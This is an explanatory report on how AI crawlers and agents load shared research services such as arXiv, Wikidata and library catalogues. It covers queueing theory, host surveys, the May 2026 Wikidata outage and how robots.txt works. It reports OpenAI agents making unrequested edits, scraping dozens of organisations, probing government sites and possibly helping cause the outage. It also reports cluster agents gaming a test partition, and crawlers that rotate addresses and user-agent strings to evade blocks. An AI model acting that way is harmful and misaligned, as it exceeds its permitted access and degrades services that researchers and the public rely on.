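# Limiting AI agents' load on shared public research infrastructure

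## What is shared research infrastructure, and what does a request cost it?

Shared research infrastructure is the set of computer services that researchers share because no single laboratory could sensibly run them for itself. It includes preprint servers such as arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review; bibliographic and biomedical databases such as PubMed and Europe PMC; the repositories where universities keep their researchers' papers and data; and Wikidata, the database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Nearly all of these are free and open to anyone. University computing clusters also count, although only people with an account can use them. Their weak point is the login nodes, the few front-end computers where all users edit files and submit jobs to a far larger pool of machines. At the University of Southern California, thousands of people share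 a handful of login nodes, according to *AI Coding Agents*, a user guide from the university's computing centre, USC CARC.

Programs have long used these services alongside people, but the volume of automated requests rose around 2024. Crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages in bulk by following links or lists, began collecting text and images to train AI models, and many hosts struggled to keep their sites up. AI agents now add to this traffic. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as web requests, to finish a task. *Agon* (2026) describes one that carries out research projects; when its developers applied it to biology, they extended its literature tool from arXiv to PubMed and Europe PMC. One such system isn't a problem, but whether free services can stay up and remain open when very many send requests at once depends first on the resources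 each request uses.

### Who pays, and for whom

arXiv has no paywall and carries no advertisements. It spent about $6.7 million in fiscal year 2025 and fell $297,000 short, Physics Today (2026) reported. The money comes from the Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, from research grants by the US agencies NSF and NASA, and from membership fees that universities and libraries pay by choice. Cornell Tech, arXiv's home until it became an independent non-profit in July 2026, had been covering the gap. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia and Wikidata, raises its own funds and counts on readers who turn into contributors and donors, as its staff members Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, explained to internet engineers. A crawler turns into neither. A university library pays for its catalogue out of the library budget, which does not grow because a million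 more requests arrived.

The founding documents of these services provide for use by programs as well as people. The definition of open access in the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) gives any user the right to read and copy articles, and also to "crawl them for indexing, pass them as data to software". The FAQ also explains that "free" means free for readers, since somebody always pays to produce the literature. It treats peer review as the main expense of an open-access journal, at $200 to $500 an article, which was reasonable when one more download cost next to nothing.

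Repositories depend on machines to reach readers, because most people find a paper through a search engine or an aggregator that has indexed the repository. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots*, a newsletter item on work by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), therefore calls machine users "a critical constituency". At Wikidata, the extreme case, the query service completed 82.2 million queries in four weeks of February and March 2018. TU Dresden's *Wikidata SPARQL Logs* classed only 872,555 of them, about 1%, as "organic", meaning that a person wanted the answer there and then. The researchers estimated this share from the software that sent each query and from the query's timing and pattern, but no plausible error would make people the majority. A host that blocked every program would give up much of what it was set up to do.

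### What happens to a request

A request is a short message that names the page the client wants. It carries the client's IP address, the number to which the network delivers the answer, and a *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the client's software. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, includes "GPTBot" in this line. A client can put false information there, and one IP address may belong to a single laptop or to a whole campus.

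A host does the least work when it delivers a page it has already made. Wikimedia runs two main data centres and five smaller ones that hold a *cache*, a store of ready copies of pages that people nearby have recently requested. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains that if the cache has a copy of the requested page, the reader gets that copy. If nobody has asked for the page in a while, the request goes on to a main data centre, which sends the page back and leaves a copy in the cache for the next reader. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day. The page views by themselves were manageable because nearly everyone wanted the same page, which could be served from the cache.

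Crawlers read in bulk and reach pages that no person has opened for months, so their requests miss the cache far more often than people's do. During a migration, Mueller and colleagues noticed that only a fraction of the traffic hitting the main data centres ran JavaScript as a browser would. They then found that at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic came from bots, though bots made up only about 35% of page views. If both percentages count comparable requests, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive.

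A database query takes even more server time, because the server has to compute the answer, possibly for the first time. Wikidata accepts queries in a formal language, and users can make them as broad as they like. Engineers gave the time limit as 60 seconds in *WDQS*, a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's bug tracker. If an ordinary page took ten milliseconds of server time, a query that ran to the limit would take as long as 6,000 pages. A query that exceeds the limit uses that time and returns nothing to the client.

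Search filters, which librarians call facets, narrow a search by language, date, subject or location, and they make an ordinary website work much like a query service. Each combination of filters has its own web address, and a crawler that follows links treats every address as a new page. Twenty on/off filters give 2²⁰ addresses, a little over a million, for the same collection. Acquia, a web hosting company, warns customers that these requests bypass the cache and reach the application, the database and the search engine. The Drop Times' *Faceted Search Design Fails Under Automated Crawling in Drupal Implementations* reported that one site where bots were working through the combinations had nearly two million visits a day and a cache that answered fewer than 20% of requests. If a site's cache normally answers 90% of requests, a drop to 20% means the machines behind it handle eight times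 as many requests from the same traffic.

Relatively few requests can overload a library catalogue. In all of November 2024, the catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) received 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music". On 4 December it received 11,329. Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI*, counted 648,861 requests that day, more than a fifth of them with 15 or more filters. Casden told Panitch (2025), in *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, that a person might apply half a dozen. The requests averaged between seven and eight a second, with bursts of thousands a minute. A server delivering cached pages could easily handle even those bursts, but the catalogue was intermittently unavailable to students that week.

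### Why overload comes suddenly

Queueing theory explains why a service can seem healthy until shortly before it fails. Take a server that can complete μ requests a second on average, while λ requests a second arrive. Assume that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that the work each one needs also varies at random (exponentially, in the textbook version), and that all of them wait in one line for one server. A new request finds on average L others in the system. Each needs 1/μ seconds, and so does the newcomer, which makes its mean response time T = (L + 1)/μ. In a steady state the number of requests present equals the arrival rate times the time each one stays, so L = λT. Substituting gives

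T = 1/(μ − λ).

A service that can handle 100 requests a second has a mean response time of 20 milliseconds at 50 arrivals a second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and a full second at 99. Traffic can therefore grow by 80%, from 50 to 90, without readers noticing, but another 10% makes responses ten times slower. At 100, the queue grows for as long as the load lasts. This is consistent with what *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) reports, that most online collections do not recognise bot traffic until it affects their service.

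A service can also slow down without any extra traffic if each request takes longer to process. If the average request takes a tenth longer, capacity drops from 100 requests a second to about 91, and at a steady 90 requests a second the response time rises from 0.1 seconds to 1.1 seconds. A run of heavily filtered searches has this effect. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) draws the same distinction for courts and benefit offices, which AI agents can swamp with either more submissions or more complicated ones. It adds that a cap on the number of requests is unlikely to help much with the complicated ones.

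Real servers differ from the model. An application usually has several workers. Brown University Library's *Monitoring Passenger’s Requests in Queue over time* shows a server with six processes and a queue for requests that find all six busy. With several workers, delays stay low until the load is higher, then rise more sharply. Bots also tend to arrive in bursts, which produce longer queues than random arrivals do at the same average load. Real queues also have a maximum length. UNC's catalogue returned the error "queue full" when 500 or more searches were running at once, compared with perhaps 100 in normal heavy use.

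The model also has a fixed arrival rate, but in practice clients react to delay. At UNC, slow responses led to long queues and repeated attempts at the same query, which Casden and colleagues call a "vicious cycle". Lyrasis, a non-profit that supports libraries and archives, observed that AI harvesters often slow down or pause when a site falters. Whether a service recovers from overload depends a good deal on whether its clients retry or back off.

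### Crawlers, AI agents and user-triggered fetches

Automated clients differ in ways that affect load. A *user-triggered fetch* is a page request that an AI system makes because a person asked it something.

| Client | What starts it | How it chooses pages | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | The operator's decision to collect or index sites | Follows links or works through a list | Days or longer, often with return visits |
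| AI agent | A task from a person or another program | The model picks each request in the light of the last result | Until it finishes or gives up, from minutes to days |
| User-triggered fetch | A person's question | Opens what the question seems to call for | Seconds, typically for one request |

In their documentation, the companies that run these clients distinguish between the types in the first and last rows. Google describes a crawler as a program that discovers and scans websites automatically, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for its training crawler and ChatGPT-User for visits prompted by a user's question.

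Agents are harder to classify. Schmitz and colleagues define them broadly enough to include a consumer chatbot with web search, which makes only a handful of user-triggered fetches. Other agents search and read repeatedly through the night after a person types one sentence. Google already publishes a separate list of ag
IP addresses within its user-triggered group.

The best measurements of how agents behave on a shared service come from a computing cluster. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, recorded activity on the login nodes of Harvard's main research cluster for nearly four weeks in July 2026. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known tool such as Claude Code or Codex. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute and people 0.17, a ratio of 20.8, and the agents kept working through nights and weekends. Agents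 also made 1.7 times as many scheduler queries per job. An agent may check in a tight loop whether its job has finished, while a person comes back later. The people who use agents may be busier researchers to begin with, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and commands on a login node are not web requests. But the difference is large enough that some of it would remain after a fair amount of correction.

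### The shared-cost problem

The queueing formula also gives the delay that one client causes for others. Each extra request adds λ/(μ − λ)² seconds to the total waiting time of all other requests. On the server with a capacity of 100 requests a second, that is 20 milliseconds at 50 arrivals a second, the same as the sender's own wait. At 90 arrivals a second, the sender waits 0.1 seconds and adds 0.9 seconds to the others' total wait. At 99, the sender waits one second and adds 99 seconds. At that load, a client's operator who looks only at its own response times sees about a hundredth of the delay it is causing.

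A bot's operator gets a page to train on or an answer for a customer, while the host pays for the servers and staff hours. Lyrasis points out that a bot's request can also trigger requests to outside services, using up quotas or running up bills there. Wikimedia says, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Petrillo and Müller found that newer companies often did not understand the cost they were causing, while several teams at a big company might take the same data without knowing about each other. At UNC, bots spent days fetching the same catalogue records by different paths. Their operators had little reason to notice or care, and Casden guessed that they did neither.

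Hosts may be partly at fault. HaeB, an editor commenting on the Wikipedia community newspaper's reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues, objected that the Foundation had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to scrape it. The complaint is fair for images, but Mueller replied that crawlers also take material the Foundation does offer in bulk, because companies prefer a tool that works on any site. Writing special code for one host's bulk copy takes up the crawler operator's engineering time and mostly benefits the host.

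Agents can cause these problems without bad intent or unusual requests. Harvard's agents sent 1.07% of their jobs to the partition set aside for short tests, compared with 0.29% for people, probably because jobs start sooner there. This is sensible for each agent, but if they all do it, jobs there will no longer start sooner.

Computing centres can count an agent's load against the user who runs it, a remedy that open websites lack. *Diamond Agent* (2026) explains that a coding agent loads a login node because it runs for a long time and keeps exchanging messages with the model's provider. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* therefore requires users to start such tools on a compute node, where the load counts against their own allocation. Clemson can enforce this because every user has an account, whereas arXiv can identify a requester only by IP address and user-agent string.

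## How much strain do crawlers and agents cause?

Open websites have no user accounts with which to measure use, so much of the evidence about the load on them comes from asking the people who run them. Two organisations did this in April 2025 and found problems almost everywhere, but the way each one asked made reports of problems likely.

### Two surveys of hosts

The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) sent its members a brief survey and received 66 replies. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, count 22 from Canada and the United States, 22 from Europe, nine from Latin America, six from Asia, four from Australasia, two from Africa and one of unknown origin. According to Knowledgespeak, a news site about scholarly publishing, more than 90% of respondents (at least 60) encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week.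 Many also reported disruptions, but the 90% figure counts everyone who regularly encountered bots, whether or not the bots disrupted their service.

Raskinet, who manages open science at the University of Liège, says repositories are a prime target for crawlers because their content has scientific value, their metadata are well structured, and they have many search filters and few technical barriers.

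The invitation probably pushed the result upwards, because repository managers who had noticed no problem had little reason to reply. COAR (2025) began its call for responses by telling members that more and more AI bots were crawling repositories and that some caused outages. It also announced a task force on the problem.

The GLAM-E Lab, which works on access to the digital collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums, posted its survey to mailing lists for people who look after such collections. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania responded, from national libraries to small community organisations, and the lab followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email. Thirty-nine institutions reported increased traffic. Of those, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be involved, three thought they were not, and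 two did not know how to measure it. Weinberg, who wrote the study, warned that it "almost certainly reflects a strong response bias", since people who had problems with bots were more likely to respond and to agree to an interview.

A second weakness is that Weinberg's summary describes the 27 institutions as blaming bots that collect AI training data, but the survey asked them only whether they attributed the increase to "bot traffic". Some may have meant search engine crawlers, or just a lot of requests from unfamiliar addresses.

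Together, the two surveys still show that the complaints came from more than a few hosts. They can't establish what share of all repositories is in trouble, and adding their counts could count some institutions twice, since a university library could have answered both.

### Minutes of overload, and when they fall

Weinberg told The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that swarms of bots usually last for minutes, or perhaps an hour or two. A chart from one institution in the GLAM-E study shows one such incident. The server's processor load stayed below 25% until shortly before 12:20, then jumped to 100%. Staff rebooted the server, but when it came back at about 12:37, the load immediately returned to 100% because the bots were still sending requests. By 12:55 the bots had gone and the load was back to normal.

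Other institutions in the study had different experiences. One normally had about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month it had around 10,000. Another had an incident of about three minutes every day, or about 18 hours a year. A third had one swarm in five months. Some respondents had found bots that did not noticeably affect the service, and seven of the 43 were taking no measures against bots.

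A few hours of downtime can matter a lot at the wrong time. An employee of a university thesis office commented under the Scholarly Kitchen interview that the site where students must submit their theses to graduate had been slow and often unavailable during the spring submission season. The university pays for its servers by usage, so its bill also rose during that period.

Few hosts can say how fast their bot traffic grew before an incident like this. Google Analytics, which many use, leaves bots out of its visitor counts. In Weinberg's example, a first swarm takes a server from 15% to 35% of its capacity, and nobody notices. A later one takes it to 90%, and things start to break. One institution in the study had considered better monitoring the year before, but its leadership decided it wasn't worth the cost.

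Numbers that hosts report during an incident also need some care. Another commenter under the interview wrote that bots had hit PSIref, a free index of scholarly literature, at over a million requests a second. Petrillo and Müller put page views across all Wikimedia projects at about 25 billion a month, which is a little under 10,000 a second. Even if each page view takes several requests, a small index is unlikely to have drawn many times Wikimedia's traffic. The commenter may have meant a million a day, or misread a dashboard.

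### What Wikimedia measured

Wikimedia's engineers monitor its traffic continuously, so its figures are better than survey data. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50%. Mueller and colleagues attributed most of the growth to programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

The extra traffic from crawlers used up the spare capacity that Wikimedia keeps for busy days, but did not take the sites down by itself. After Jimmy Carter's death, quite a few people opened his page and also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled network traffic. A few of Wikimedia's connections to the internet filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic. Mueller and colleagues acknowledged that Wikimedia's network should have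 been able to carry the surge, and blamed the steady load from crawlers for the lack of room.

Mueller and colleagues gave the 50% as growth in media downloads, which is what the engineers originally described, but Petrillo and Müller's slides give it as growth in "bandwidth usage" in general. Media files probably account for most of Wikimedia's bandwidth, so the two numbers may be close.

Wikimedia's other well-known figure, that bots send at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, covers all bots, including search engines, researchers' scripts and commercial data collectors as well as AI crawlers. Wikimedia inferred the figure partly from which clients ran JavaScript. A bot that operates a real browser would look like a person on that test, so the true share may be higher. Neither Mueller and colleagues nor Petrillo and Müller divide the 65% between crawlers that gather training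 data and agents that carry out tasks.

Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views. If the total of 25 billion page views a month includes bot traffic, bots open nearly nine billion pages a month, or about 3,400 every second. They also visit parts of Wikimedia's infrastructure that few readers know about, such as the bug tracker and the site where developers review one another's code. Mueller and colleagues reported that crawlers constantly disrupt the work of the team that keeps the sites running, which has to block the heaviest ones before readers notice them.

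### The query service outage of May 2026

In May 2026, automated traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service for nearly four days. The engineers who dealt with the disruption recorded it in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's bug tracker.

The service runs in two data centres, one in Virginia and one in Texas. Its servers hold a copy of Wikidata's facts in a database program called Blazegraph. A separate program, the updater, sends the servers editors' changes to Wikidata so that the answers stay current.

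On Thursday 7 May, scrapers (crawlers that copy data in bulk) began to send the Virginia servers more work than they could finish. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which summarises Wikimedia's incident report, puts the start at 15:10 UTC. Queries timed out for many users, and at the peak, half of all outside requests timed out.

The overload then stopped the updates. The query service has a throttle that rejects requests with the error "too many requests" when the load gets too high. The throttle also applied to the updater, so the overloaded servers rejected Wikidata's own changes along with outside queries. By 17:00 UTC, all the Virginia servers had fallen further behind Wikidata than the engineers' target allowed. Six servers eventually answered queries with data more than 20 hours old.

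The stale data set off a safeguard in Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata. When the query servers fall too far behind, Wikibase slows down requests to wikidata.org. Engineers explained during an earlier incident that programs editing Wikidata are told to slow down once the delay passes ten minutes. This is sensible when edits arrive faster than the query servers can process them, but in May the edits weren't the cause, and slowing them did nothing about the scrapers. The scrapers' queries had therefore slowed Wikidata, which volunteers edit, as well as the query service.

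The engineers' first rate limits reduced query timeouts, but the data on the Virginia servers kept getting older. On Friday morning they took the main group of Virginia servers out of service for about an hour so that updates could get through. After the servers returned, the update delay began to grow again, and the engineers put stricter limits on the clients that were querying most aggressively. One engineer had also written a small change to let the updater bypass the throttle, but decided not to install it just before a weekend without having thought through its side effects. That was probably wise, but it left the fault in place.

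The outage continued through the weekend despite the limits. The engineers had chosen whom to limit using a sample of one in every 128 web requests across all of Wikimedia's projects. On Monday they read the query service's own logs and found a scraper that was not in the sample. They applied a rule against it, and timeouts returned to their usual level. According to Novaknown, the outage ended at 13:50 UTC on 11 May, 94 hours and 40 minutes after it started. Some of the earlier limits had also affected legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted those limits.

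A sample of requests can reveal clients that send many of them, but a client can do damage to a query service with relatively few. Suppose a scraper sends one query a second and each runs to the 60-second limit. By the relation L = λT, 60 of its queries are then running at any moment. Of its 86,400 queries a day, about 675 would appear in a 1-in-128 sample, alongside more than six million page views from the rest of Wikimedia. The scraper would be even harder to spot if it used many IP addresses. An address that sent 100 queries would have about a 46% chance, (127/128)¹⁰⁰, of being absent from the sample. These numbers are only illustrative, but they may help explain how competent engineers could miss the client for a weekend.

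They had been in a similar position six months before, on 10 November 2025, when the query service slowed down twice, once for about 20 minutes in Texas and once for more than two hours in both data centres. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that the usual tools showed no "blatantly abusive traffic". Two engineers searched the detailed logs and banned one client that had a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries. By then the load had fallen, and they could not tell whether the ban had made any difference.

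In May they had better evidence that the scraper was a cause, because the timeouts stopped when they acted against it. But the query service was already in poor condition, so the scraper may not have been the only cause. The service ran on Blazegraph, which its developers had abandoned in 2018, and Novaknown cites an earlier case in which damaged data took about 60 days to repair. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, dated Wikidata's "crisis" to 2015, years before AI companies began collecting data on this scale. Bluerasberry develops tools that depend on Wikidata and declared an interest in them, but the age of the software supports the point that the service had problems before the scrapers arrived. A sturdier service might have coped with the same scrapers, and query results would probably have stayed much more current if the throttle had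 exempted the updater.

### What Wikimedia said about OpenAI's agents

In their record, the engineers blame scrapers but don't name anyone who ran them. Almost five months later, on 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement about AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes it at length. According to the statement, the agents called Wikimedia's public APIs millions of times. They also fetched millions of pages, most of them from Wikidata and the media collection Wikimedia Commons, and sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the query service. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage in May.

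Some news reports made the connection sound firmer than Wikimedia's original wording did. *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, reports Wikimedia as saying that the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the disruption. Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the engineers found on the Monday.

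The totals can't show whether the queries contributed to the outage either. In 2018 the query service completed 82.2 million queries in four weeks, or about 122,000 an hour. At that rate, even 900,000 queries, about the most that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, would be little more than seven hours of traffic, and they would be hard to notice if spread over several months. But if they had all arrived during the four-day outage and each had run for the full 60 seconds, about 160 would have been running at any moment, which could well have been a serious burden. Without knowing when each query ran and for how long, about the most anyone can say is that they "may have contributed."

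The agents' page requests look small next to the rest of Wikimedia's bot traffic. Ten million pages would be 0.04% of one month's page views. But the count includes only agents that one investigation identified, and that investigation concentrated on OpenAI. The count is therefore a minimum for OpenAI's agents and is of very little use for estimating requests from everybody else's.

OpenAI did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated them, was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, and would keep sharing relevant information. Wikimedia's case rests on its own investigation and on research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack. The agents made test edits, nearly all of them on practice pages, and some wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. These traces probably made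 them easier to recognise than agents that only read pages, which leave only log entries.

Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, told Engadget she was worried by how hard it had been to investigate the activity and trace it to its source. OpenAI, which ran the agents, has said it is searching 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Bot Mutiny reported. Two weeks of that would cost more than arXiv spends in a year. By late September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. One of its grounds for sending a notice is that an agent impaired the availability of a service. Wikimedia says it found the activity on its sites itself.

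Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents had scraped data from the websites of more than 50 public and private organisations over six months in 2026. That gives some idea of how widely the agents ranged, but it doesn't show how much load they caused, because each site might have received ten requests or ten million.

### Why hosts often cannot tell

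A page request doesn't show why it was made. The same request for a thesis could come from a crawler building a training set, an agent checking a reference, or a student. The user-agent string doesn't reliably identify the source either, since anyone can pretend to be "AIbot", as Petrillo and Müller point out.

Hosts therefore resort to judging crawlers by their behaviour, which is ambiguous. In late 2024 Lyrasis described one harvester that sent simultaneous requests from over 200 IP addresses, and others that changed their user-agent string with every request. Respondents to the GLAM-E survey later reported hundreds of thousands or even millions of addresses, each of which behaved well on its own. The University of Victoria's OS Policy Observatory adds that bots can get stuck in endless loops, requesting thousands of links that lead nowhere, which looks much like a deliberate attack. One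 GLAM-E respondent was visited by AI scrapers and search engines at the same time and could not tell which had brought the server down. Search engine visits had also increased from one or two a month to almost daily.

Much of what hosts call AI traffic is therefore identified by educated guess. Weinberg describes attribution as "more art than science". Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* describes the aggressive crawlers in COAR's survey as "often assumed to be AI bots". The assumption is reasonable, because the traffic grew alongside the AI industry's demand for data, some of the crawlers identify themselves by the names of AI companies, and someone building a training set would download entire collections, as these programs do. But a crawler run by a search start-up or a firm that collects data to sell would look much the same in a host's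 logs.

Separating agents from crawlers is harder still. An agent that works through a list of 10,000 papers makes the same requests as a crawler with the same list. Their purposes can also overlap. Novaknown reported that OpenAI paused training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had probed US government websites. If those agents were running as part of the training, their requests were both agent traffic and training traffic. Harvard's computing centre could count agents on its login nodes only because it could see which program had started each process, and a website doesn't have that information.

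Both surveys and Wikimedia's traffic figures come from the first half of 2025, when agents were much less common than they are now, so crawlers collecting in bulk probably caused most of the strain they describe. For 2026, one outage in which agents may have played a part has been described in detail, but there is no count that covers agents in general. Agents' share of the strain has very likely grown, but nobody has published a figure for open research services showing by how much.

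One institution in the GLAM-E study had a dashboard that followed ten named bots over 30 days, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and Apple. Respondents to the study generally found that bigger, established companies named their bots accurately and that lesser-known operators often did not. A count of named bots is therefore likely to overstate the share of bot traffic that comes from companies that identify themselves, and it leaves out the clients that a host would most like to find.

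## What does robots.txt ask of a crawler, and who obeys it?

Website owners wanted to tell crawlers from readers almost as soon as crawlers appeared. Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked anyone who ran a robot, as people then called a crawler, to publish its IP address so that he could pick out its visits in his server's logs. In the same year Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, began *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993) by asking robot authors whether they really needed a robot, because robots "put a strain on network and processing resources all over the world".

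Crawlers were overwhelming Koster's site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), so he proposed a text file in which a site could list the pages that robots should leave alone. Robot authors discussed the proposal on their mailing list and agreed on a version on 30 June 1994. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the problems that led to the proposal. Some robots had "swamped servers with rapid-fire requests" or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had followed links into very deep trees of generated pages, or triggered scripts that cast votes.

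The robots.txt file sat at the top level of a site. A "User-agent" line named a robot, and "Disallow" lines listed the beginnings of the addresses it should not fetch. Hosts needed no new software, and a robot had to fetch only one extra file. One example in the 1994 text disallows a section of a site with the comment "This is an infinite virtual URL space". That comment would also fairly describe the search filters in a modern library catalogue.

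arXiv already had a robots.txt file in early 1994, before the robot authors had settled the format. In March it posted a warning, *Robots Beware* (1994), which is still on the site in an updated form. arXiv blames many of its accidental outages on "well-intentioned but thoughtless novices" whose programs download every link they find. It gives priority to people who use the site interactively, but it also works with large search engines and runs separate interfaces for other programs. Its *bulk data* page sends harvesters to export.arxiv.org, a copy of the collection set aside for them. arXiv also backs its request with a threat: it cuts off sites that break the rules, and if they keep sending rapid requests, it treats them as attackers.

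### Why compliance paid

Nobody enforced the 1994 standard, as its own text states, yet most robot authors followed it, partly because there were few enough robots for one person to track. In *Important*, Koster (1994) announced a page where he was gathering information about active robots. Four months later, in *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) reported that most robots in operation already used the standard or soon would.

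Peers also criticized operators who behaved badly. Connolly's *No Nasty Robots!* (1994) quotes an exchange in which Nick Arnett warned that his spider would hit servers "fairly hard". Roy Fielding, later an editor of the HTTP standard, replied that this was "just plain irresponsible".

Search engines had a more practical reason to obey robots.txt. Ignoring it risked their access to useful pages and mostly gained them temporary files and endless generated pages. Site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent, and a programming guide from O'Reilly explains that many administrators welcomed robots because they wanted search engines to list their sites.

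Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that a voluntary system like robots.txt works when the main crawler operators and the sites want compatible things. The big search engines' good behaviour kept the damage from everyone else tolerable. They contrast search engines with scrapers, whose operators want as much data as possible and often ignore the file. A company that trains a model on a repository's papers has less to lose than a search engine, since it can finish copying them before anyone blocks it.

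### The rules in RFC 9309

The format remained informal for 28 years. Koster (1996), in *RFC, draft 1*, wrote a more precise version and added an "Allow" line, but it did not become an official standard. That happened in 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a specification by Koster and three Google employees. A university repository might use a file like this one:

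```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
Crawl-delay: 30

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Under *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler first looks for its own name in the file, ignoring capitalization. ExampleBot finds a group of rules under its name and follows only that group. Crawlers that the file doesn't name follow the group marked with an asterisk. A host can easily overlook that the general rules don't apply to a crawler with its own group. The repository above may have wanted to keep ExampleBot away from both its drafts and its search pages, but the file lets ExampleBot run unlimited searches.

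The crawler then compares the address it wants with the paths in its group, starting from the first character. The address /search?language=finnish&subject=music begins with /search, so a crawler in the general group may not fetch it. The address /search/help matches two rules, and the longer one applies, so the crawler may fetch the help page. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equally specific, the Allow rule applies. The crawler may also fetch any page that no rule matches.

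An asterisk inside a path stands for any run of characters, so "Disallow: /*filter=" covers every address that contains "filter=". In a catalogue with twenty on/off filters, a line like this would keep each crawler that obeyed it from requesting about a million addresses.

What a crawler does when it can't get robots.txt matters a lot for an overloaded service. The crawler may fetch anything on the site if the server answers with a code from 400 to 499, such as "not found", but it must treat the whole site as closed if the code is from 500 to 599. If that error lasts for a long time, say 30 days, the crawler may keep using an old copy of the file or assume that there is none.

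Obedient crawlers therefore stay away from a server that fails under load and returns errors, which is what the host needs. But the usual reply from a rate limit, "too many requests", has the code 429, so the standard, read literally, lets a crawler fetch the whole site if the rate limit stops it from reading robots.txt. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, applied the rule as written when they read the files of 600 start-up companies' websites. They counted the seven sites that replied with 401, 403 or 429 as open to every crawler, but warned that a firewall may have been refusing their requests.

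A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a rule added during an emergency may take a day to reach even a compliant crawler. The rule about server errors has the same delay, since a crawler with a fresh copy doesn't need to request the file again. Because swarms of bots usually last for minutes or an hour or two, robots.txt can prevent an incident but is of little use once one has begun.

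Koster and colleagues also warn that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still fetch a page it disallows, and anyone can read the file to find paths the host would rather not publicize.

### The missing speed limit

The "Crawl-delay" line in the sample file specifies a 30-second wait between requests for each crawler. It is the only line about speed, and RFC 9309 doesn't define it. The standard allows crawlers to interpret additional lines but doesn't require them to, so an operator can honour or ignore the delay and still comply.

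Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, wrote that robots were by then expected to wait at least 30 seconds between requests, which was too fast for some sites and too slow for others. He discussed adding a "hit rate" line and another for preferred visiting hours, but recommended neither, because more lines would make the file harder to write and to obey, and some robot authors might support only part of it. He also objected that one rate would have to apply to a whole site, although some parts might need a different one. This objection still holds, since a database query can use thousands of times as much server time as an ordinary page.

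A delay also makes large collections slow to read. At one page every 30 seconds, a crawler reads 2,880 pages a day and needs about five weeks to read 100,000. A search engine that wants to keep its index current therefore has a reason to ignore the delay.

The delay applies to each crawler separately, so it doesn't limit the total load on the host. Two hundred crawlers that each wait 30 seconds between requests together send nearly seven requests a second. That is not far below the average rate on the day in December 2024 when crawlers worked through the University of North Carolina's catalogue.

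### Which declared bots comply?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the first large controlled test of robots.txt at Duke University, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They collected logs from 36 of the university's websites over 40 days and found 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks, starting with the usual file, which disallowed almost nothing, and then using three stricter versions. The first of these set a 30-second crawl delay, the second allowed most bots into only one section of the site, and the third disallowed the whole site for them. At the university's request, eight crawlers, including those of Google and Bing, kept their normal access under the last two versions.

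For the crawl delay, a bot's score was the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other files, it was the share of its requests that went to permitted pages. Since robots.txt is always permitted, a bot that perfectly obeyed the strictest file would fetch only robots.txt.

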